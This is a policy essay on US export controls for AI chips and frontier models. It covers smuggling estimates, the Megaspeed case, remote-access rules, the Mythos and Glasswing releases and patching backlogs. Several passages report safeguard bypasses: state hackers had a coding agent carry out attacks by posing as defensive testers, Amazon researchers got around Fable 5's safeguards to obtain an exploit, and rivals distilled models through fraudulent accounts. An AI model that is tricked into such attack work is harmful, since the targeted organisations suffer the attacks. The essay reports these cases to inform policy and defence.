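A government can track AI chips in a way it never could track encryption software, because few factories can make the chips, buyers can't copy them, and they are expensive. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, or about $34,000 a chip. The developer of a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town.

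A server worth several hundred thousand dollars fits on a pallet, which makes smuggling profitable. Controlling where chips go also doesn't control who uses them, because an engineer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia. A Chinese chipmaker, by contrast, can use ASML's machines only in its own fab.

Chip controls are much better at limiting scale than at preventing first access. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, and reported using 2.788 million chip-hours:

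2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,360 hours ≈ 57 days

A company can buy two thousand chips before a rule takes effect or smuggle them in afterwards, and no plausible level of enforcement would keep every capable Chinese company below that number. But a company needs chips for more than the final training run. It also runs many experiments to find out what is worth training, and it may have millions of customers to serve once the model is finished. A company that is short of chips has to cut back on training, experiments or serving customers.

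### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad rule in October 2022, together with the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The rule blocked Nvidia and its American rival AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes.

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection on its H100, then the standard chip for training, without reducing its power, and sold this version in China as the H800. DeepSeek used H800s to train its V3 model. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials overrated connection speed as a chokepoint and underrated what a company could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

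In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on processing power:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

A data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence. The H800 scored the same as the H100, so Nvidia could no longer sell it in China. McGuire points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the new rule also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery.

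In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world, with different terms for different groups of countries. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

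In December 2025 the Trump administration went further and decided to allow sales to China of the H200, which has the processing power of the H100 with more and faster memory. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but on 15 January 2026 it began considering them case by case (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). One of the conditions published in the Federal Register is that a seller may ship no more than half as many of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States.

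Supporters of the H200 sales hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. In February the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) predicted that the sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, but found no sign that they were weakening China's push for its own chips. That help has been small so far. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, far fewer than the cap would seem to allow. Beijing has restricted the trade as well as Washington, because it has been trying to do without American chips.

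Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still banned from sale to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put that ban into law for at least 18 months, so that no administration could lift it by changing a regulation, the way the H200 ban was lifted. On 5 December 2026, McGuire expected Congress to pass the act by the end of the year, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines.

### How many chips got through

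Every count of smuggled chips is an estimate. To add up chips of different generations, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range would be right only if hardly any smuggling went unnoticed.

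Customs records support the idea that the trade is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), found a much bigger mismatch with Taiwan, where China's reported server imports are 75 times the exports that Taiwan reports.

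That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in China's figures. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. The prices are better evidence, because the average server from Malaysia and Indonesia was worth $350,000 to $450,000, and only AI servers cost that much.

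Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is enough for about a million H100s, if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. The figure is higher than Epoch AI's median but well within its range, and it covers most of an additional year.

The known cases often involve an obscure company ordering more chips than it could plausibly use. Grunewald cites a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. According to Chinese financing documents, a company that distributes drones rents out banned Nvidia servers inside China to Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. The drone company had got the servers from an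 online alcohol retailer's subsidiary. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026 if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), American officials began to map these rentals in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

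The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that renting chips to Chinese companies let the American government see what they were doing, kept them as customers for American technology and left the government able to cut off their access later. Smuggled chips offer none of these advantages. But a rented chip trains a model just as well as a bought one, so a ban on sales that permitted unlimited rental mainly changed where Chinese companies did their computing.

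### Megaspeed and the December hearings

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell legal rental from evasion. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS extended the rules to Chinese-owned companies abroad, a newly created Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. McGuire, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, writes that Megaspeed then had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and that it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later won a large commitment from Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, borrowed billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers could ship the chips without a licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.

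American investigators have yet to establish whether Megaspeed was a shell company, meaning one that exists mainly on paper and hides the real owner or buyer. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as security. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

It is also unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips went to China. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visits to more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia, Megaspeed alone bought more than three times as many as mainland China has received under the H200 licences.

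On 1 December 2026, members of the House of Representatives questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in private for more than 11 hours. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China, but he told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules.

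The hearing didn't establish how many chips are missing, which McGuire considers its most important question. McGuire calls Huang's answers evasive. Huang said he couldn't be held responsible for whom his customers sold to. Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of those customers may have been the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker, which could buy the chips without a licence because the rules don't restrict sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

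In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, included Chinese developers' use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand among the things that "cannot be tolerated". Much of that use had been legal until two weeks before the hearing. The senators were therefore angry partly about Nvidia's conduct and partly about a gap in the rules that the government had left open for years.

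### The rule on renting chips

BIS closed most of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule it filed on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

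IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that American export law covers goods, software and technology, but does not clearly cover services such as renting out a computer. RASA is a bill that would give BIS authority over such services. The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the chip instead of the rental. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to supply "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

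Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, added up over a data centre or a group of linked ones. In H100s this is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek's training run of 2,048 chips would have been almost three times the limit. A Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips to run a finished model or a small experiment. Training needs many linked chips and running a model needs far fewer, so SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may train their models at home and run them abroad.

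The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. If they do neither, they "face future export restrictions". This is a much stronger threat to companies that need to keep buying new chips than to those that plan to run their old chips until they wear out.

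The rule's early effects went beyond its text. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, banks put loans on hold, and data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business surely came from customers with no connection to China.

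The rule leaves at least one obvious gap, because Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips.

### How far behind Chinese AI is

Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, estimates that the United States has roughly six times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies can use, whether they own or rent it. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google's AI chips with the combined power of two million H100s, about as much as all of China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

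The gap between the best Chinese and American models is much narrower. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, later placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

A lead in chips can be turned into time for comparison. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. If a follower's computing power grows at the same rate, then

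years behind = ln(gap) / ln(2.5)

and a sixfold gap puts China nearly two years behind in computing power, more than twice its lag in models. Part of the reason is that a follower can concentrate its chips on methods that the leader has already shown to work. Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones, which saves them some of the expense. And the national total is spread over many companies and uses, so it says little about the size of any one training run.

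Both sides cite DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to the best that OpenAI had offered a few months earlier. People who expected the controls to fail took this as proof, since a Chinese company had nearly caught up while they were in force. But DeepSeek trained on H800s that Nvidia had sold legally under the faulty 2022 rule, so its success is better evidence about that rule than about the stricter one that followed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

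Some also argue that scarcity made DeepSeek's engineers more inventive. The engineers did find ways to get more out of slow connections between chips. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies could use them on far larger numbers of chips. The shortage may have helped DeepSeek become more efficient without helping China close the gap.

In November 2026, news reports described delayed models at Tencent and slower growth in Alibaba's cloud business. A chip shortage would cause both. But Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying American chips, so export controls may not be the only cause of any shortage. Technology companies also delay products for many other reasons.

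Chinese-made chips have not yet made up for the shortage of Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are catching up in their specifications, but manufacturing limits keep them scarce and their software is unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

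To estimate the delay, we need to guess how many chips China would have had without the controls. China used to account for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had kept buying a fifth of the world's AI chips while American companies bought three-fifths, the American lead would now be about threefold instead of sixfold. The controls would then have doubled the lead, which at the current rate of growth amounts to a delay of nine months. This probably overstates the delay, because American companies have greatly increased their spending on AI for reasons unrelated to the controls.

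The delay in the models themselves is probably shorter. Unless Chinese companies would have overtaken American ones without the controls, it can't exceed their lag of seven or eight months, and some of that lag would exist even without the controls. We guess that the controls delay China in getting a given capability by three to six months, and have a larger effect on how many people and companies can then use it. The delay in models is much shorter than the delay in EUV machines, for which China had no smuggled or rented substitute.

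### What tighter controls could do by 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two possible American policies. Under strict enforcement, the United States would end large-scale chip rental, stop most smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Under the transactional policy, President Trump would make a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only from the big American cloud companies. Both policies require the government to shut down smuggling and unregulated rental, because Chinese companies would otherwise have no need to accept its terms.

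Strict enforcement raises the American lead in computing power in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. For a given amount of American computing power, that halves what Chinese companies have. This is plausible if Grunewald is right that smuggled and rented chips supply almost half of the computing power they use now. Enforcement can't remove the smuggled chips already running in China, but those soon become a small part of the total because computing power is growing so fast.

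By 2030 the results depend heavily on how many chips China can make for itself. The last column below expresses each lead as the computing power Chinese companies would have for every 100 units in the United States.

| Policy | China's own chip production | American lead in 2030 | Chinese computing power (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | grows slowly | 17 times | 6 |
| Strict enforcement | grows fast | 5 times | 20 |
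| Transactional | grows slowly | 5 times | 20 |
| Transactional | grows fast | 3 times | 33 |

Fast growth in Chinese chip production adds similar amounts of computing power under both policies, about 14 units under strict enforcement and 13 under the transactional policy. But it reduces the lead from 17 to 5 under strict enforcement, compared with 5 to 3 under the transactional policy. The lead falls more under strict enforcement because Chinese companies start with only 6 units, so adding 14 more than triples what they have.

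Policy matters about as much as production. Moving from strict enforcement to the transactional policy also adds 13 or 14 units, whatever happens to production. These calculations use rounded figures and assume that the United States has the same amount of computing power in every scenario, but moderate errors in the figures or the assumption would not change the pattern.

Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that denying China American chips speeds up its own chip industry, while selling or renting them to China keeps it dependent. If they are entirely right, the choice is between strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese chip production and the transactional policy with slow growth. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would make the lead larger only for a few years before that.

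The evidence so far suggests they are only partly right. Chinese chipmakers have gained customers from the controls, but the Institute for Security and Technology found that the offer of H200s didn't appear to change Beijing's plans. How fast production grows will also depend on whether Chinese fabs can get enough machines and high-bandwidth memory, and the supply of American AI chips doesn't directly affect either. If production grows about as fast under both policies, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a 17-fold lead instead of a 5-fold one, or a 5-fold lead instead of a 3-fold one.

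The two scenarios that end at five times also differ in who controls the 20 units. Under strict enforcement, they would be mostly Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, beyond American control. Under the transactional policy, most would be rented from American companies, which could watch for misuse and cut off the supply. That would give Washington more influence as long as its threat to cut off the supply was credible, and Chinese companies would have good reason to prepare for a cutoff.

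Rhodium Group considers a muddle between the two policies more likely than either, because Trump's advisers disagree with each other and China could retaliate against strict enforcement. Under a muddle, American companies would lose some of their Chinese sales and Chinese companies would still get some of the chips, while Beijing kept building its own chip industry. Recent policy fits this forecast, since within a year the Trump administration allowed H200 sales and then restricted the rental of the same chips.

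## Slowing the spread of frontier AI models

Washington uses chip controls mainly to hold back China. Other policies try to keep frontier models, the most capable AI models, from almost everyone, including criminals and terrorists. The worry is that a model that can find flaws in software or guide a novice through making a virus would be dangerous in many hands. But a finished model is software, and controls on encryption failed because software can be copied freely.

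### How a capability gets out

A trained model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that copy itself. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder, because an Nvidia H100 chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory:

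2,800 GB ÷ 80 GB = 35 chips

Just holding the weights takes 35 H100s. Few criminals own that many, but they can rent them by the hour or pay a company that already hosts the model.

A thief who copies the weights from a developer's servers gets the same file, possibly before the developer has released anything. In distillation, which requires no break-in, a company sends a stronger model a great many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Its model may not learn everything the stronger one can do, but the company avoids some of the expensive trial and error.

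Published research spreads the methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher thinks nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small tests fail in big training runs.

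Even a developer that copies nothing benefits from falling costs. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a gaming laptop in a couple of years.

Attackers can also misuse the original model without taking any of these routes. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers got its coding agent to carry out attacks by presenting them as defensive security tests. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

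### How soon open-weight models catch up

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI reports for Chinese models is a reasonable first guess for open-weight models too. But the lag for a particular dangerous ability may differ from this average across many abilities. There is more direct evidence for hacking.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 against the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In one test, the models had to get through a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, they had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google Chrome. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

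| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| V8 flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could finish a simulated attack of this kind, though the best got more than halfway for about £65 an attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish both of the AI Security Institute's simulations. If the network in the July test was one of those two, an open-weight model matched the first success in less than four months, although it succeeded much less often. The open-weight model had not caught up at all on the V8 flaws.

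The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table overstates what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Its lag behind the public versions of the closed models may therefore be shorter than its lag in raw ability.

These lags also depend on decisions in China. An American ban on open-weight releases would not restrict the Chinese model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

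### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Instead of selling the model to the public, the company started Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software so that they could fix their flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, said that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

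A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Ordinary customers had therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class.

The delay for attackers was longer, because Fable 5's safeguards blocked most of what they would want. But Anthropic's restraint did not slow other developers, so the delay lasted only until one of them offered a similar model with weaker safeguards. Kimi K3 partly ended the delay in July. We guess that limiting the release delayed ordinary criminals' attacks on weakly defended networks by three or four months, and their exploits against well-defended software by longer.

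That assumes Mythos really was ahead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and he complains that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release. If he is right, attackers already had tools as good as Mythos and the delay was close to zero. Mozilla's experience counts against him. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla might have searched harder the second time, but the gap is large, and Mythos also came out ahead in the AI Security Institute's simulations.

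Anthropic has since moved from a short list of partners to graded access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three tiers for security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks. In a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped all 50 for a user without special access, 46 for a user in the basic defensive tier and none for an authorised "red team", which attacks systems with their owners' permission. Such a scheme can restrict attackers for longer than a general ban could, because it hinders defenders less. But it depends on telling attackers from defenders, and the hackers of September 2025 had posed as defenders.

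### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed a much broader restriction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

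Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters (2026). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, officials may also have acted because they feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, but this account rests on a single source.

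Lutnick's order had a new legal basis, since it treated letting foreigners use software over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had told companies for years that this was not an export. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

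On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, after a 19-day absence.

There is little sign that the order delayed any attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, and outsiders could repeat the tests. Anyone who wanted what Amazon's researchers had extracted could have got it from another model during those 19 days.

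Defenders lost time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the cut-off had hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies. If a dangerous model is held back so that defenders can use it first, an order that takes it away from them works against that purpose.

The order also had political drawbacks. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the ban encouraged foreign customers to consider Chinese open-weight models, which no government can withdraw once people have copies. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a comparison with satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington might deny the GPS signal helped persuade Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Writing in Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser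 conclude that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls and would do better to regulate AI at home.

The episode had some useful results. Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models for testing. On 26 June, another American developer released its newest models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The order probably did more to change how American companies release models than to slow the spread of the two models it named.

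### Measures against distillation

Competitors can distill a closed model as soon as the public can use it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, roughly what a busy programmer might send in a few weeks, so each account looks ordinary by itself.

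A developer can look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, refuse customers in certain countries and demand proof of identity. It can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning and show only the answer, which gives a copier less to learn from. All of these measures annoy honest customers somewhat, and none fully prevents copying, because a copier can buy access through a middleman or use another company's model.

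We don't know how much delay these measures have caused. Moonshot released Kimi K3, the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, five months after Anthropic's accusation, so whatever Anthropic did to stop the copying hadn't kept Moonshot from progressing. Moonshot may have progressed faster with free access to Claude, but distillation can't explain all of its progress, since it also has skilled researchers. A delay of more than a few months seems unlikely because several American companies sell models of similar quality.

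Limiting a model's release is a stronger measure than detecting copiers. In April, Anthropic gave only a list of partners access to Mythos Preview, so Moonshot would have had to get around that restriction to send the model millions of questions. Once Fable 5 went on sale in June, Anthropic again had to rely on detection.

### Toner's case for adaptation buffers

Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, was replying to people who want to keep dangerous AI from spreading indefinitely. Her main example was a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They proposed tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into the models, so that terrorists and other malicious actors could never use AI to cause a catastrophe.

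Toner accepts that the danger is real, but she objects that policies of this kind aim at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. A government can monitor the few companies at the frontier, because training the best model always takes a huge amount of computing. But once the frontier has moved past a given level of ability, more people can afford to reach that level every year. To keep restricting it, the government would eventually have to monitor people with a few chips in the basement, and Toner thinks this would fail and do great damage to freedom.

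Toner uses nuclear weapons to make the point. Suppose the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Controls on enrichment plants would work at first, but eventually anyone with a large plot of land would fall under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Fortunately, she says, nuclear technology has not developed this way.

Centrifuges also became easier to build, as Kemp found, so the difference between them and AI is largely one of speed. Ordinary states took decades to become able to build centrifuges, while an AI capability can reach ordinary companies within a year or two. A centrifuge programme also needs uranium, buildings and years of practice, which give inspectors something to find. Even with stolen plans, a weak nuclear programme had to do much of the work itself, whereas a weak group of hackers can download a finished model made by one of the world's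 best laboratories.

Toner instead recommends using the adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests training the operators of power grids and water systems, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning how to recover from a large attack. She also supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as waiting months or years before releasing an open version of a new capability.

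The broader idea comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues. They contrast policies that change which AI capabilities exist or who has them with policies that reduce the harm once people have them. An adaptive policy can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. If a gang planned to attack a hospital's computers, the police might arrest its members beforehand, the hospital might patch its software, and good backups would let the hospital reopen quickly if both measures failed.

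In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since a persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, and that defences are better placed downstream, for example in email filters. They also object that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. The June directive is a fair example, since a letter to one company deprived defenders in many countries of a tool on the same evening.

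The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare. They are also often more worried about losing control of AI than about terrorists.

### When more delay stops helping

How much restriction is worth asking for depends on how long the defences take. Count the months from the day a capability first appears:

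exposure = months until defences are ready − months until the capability is common

If this comes out negative, the exposure is zero. Suppose a capability becomes common after 8 months and the defences take 14. Attackers then have 6 months in which to exploit the gap. A restriction that delays the spread by 4 months changes the sum as follows:

without the restriction: 14 − 8 = 6 months

with the restriction: 14 − (8 + 4) = 2 months

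A 6-month delay would eliminate the exposure because the defences would be in place by then, so a longer delay would add no protection.

The restriction helps less if it also slows the defenders. If they can't use the new model and their work takes 16 months as a result, the exposure is 16 − 12 = 4 months, and half the benefit is lost. Starting early also helps. If defenders saw the capability coming and began work 3 months before it appeared, they would finish in month 11, cutting the exposure from 6 months to 3 without restricting anyone. This is why Toner also wants better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do.

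In practice, some organisations are safe in the first month and others never are, so each group needs a separate calculation.

### Software patching after Mythos

Mythos allows a rough test. If its abilities took the example's 8 months to become common, they were common by early December 2026, while defences that took 14 months would not be ready until June 2027. The outcome depends on whether programmers are repairing the flaws fast enough.

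Anthropic publishes a running count of its vulnerability disclosures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures in a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
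| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period, while Anthropic reported about 650 new ones. At that pace, they would have fixed about 1,300 by June 2027, roughly a quarter of those already reported by November. Fixing the rest would take until 2030.

The situation is probably less bad than that. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, at the maintainers' request, and some will be false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic may also miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. But even if half of the reports are worthless, repairing the flaws in the other half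 would take until the middle of 2028 at the present pace.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, calls the results "a staggering failure" and counts only 217 fixes. *Glasswing* (Patrick Cornelißen, 2026) traces the difference between that count and the figure of 629 to definitions. The lower figure covers entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the higher one includes every patch a maintainer has published, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. On either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

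Companies that repair their own products have been much faster than open-source maintainers. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single Firefox release. Customers of an Anthropic code-scanning tool used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, nearly four times as many as open-source maintainers patched in over five months. The Hacker News reports that Glasswing's partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws by July. The number they have fixed is not public, so it is hard to judge their repairs, which are the most important part of the project.

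A patch protects nobody until people install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. The campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and systems missing old updates. A hospital two years behind on its updates gains little when someone finds and fixes a new flaw.

So the extra months helped some defenders more than others. A large software company with its own security staff could probably make good use of the first few months and would need few more. In another four months of restriction, volunteer maintainers working at the present pace would write patches for about 400 of the roughly 4,500 reports still open in November. Paying more people to check reports and write patches would help these maintainers more than a longer restriction. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed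 time to design the patches.

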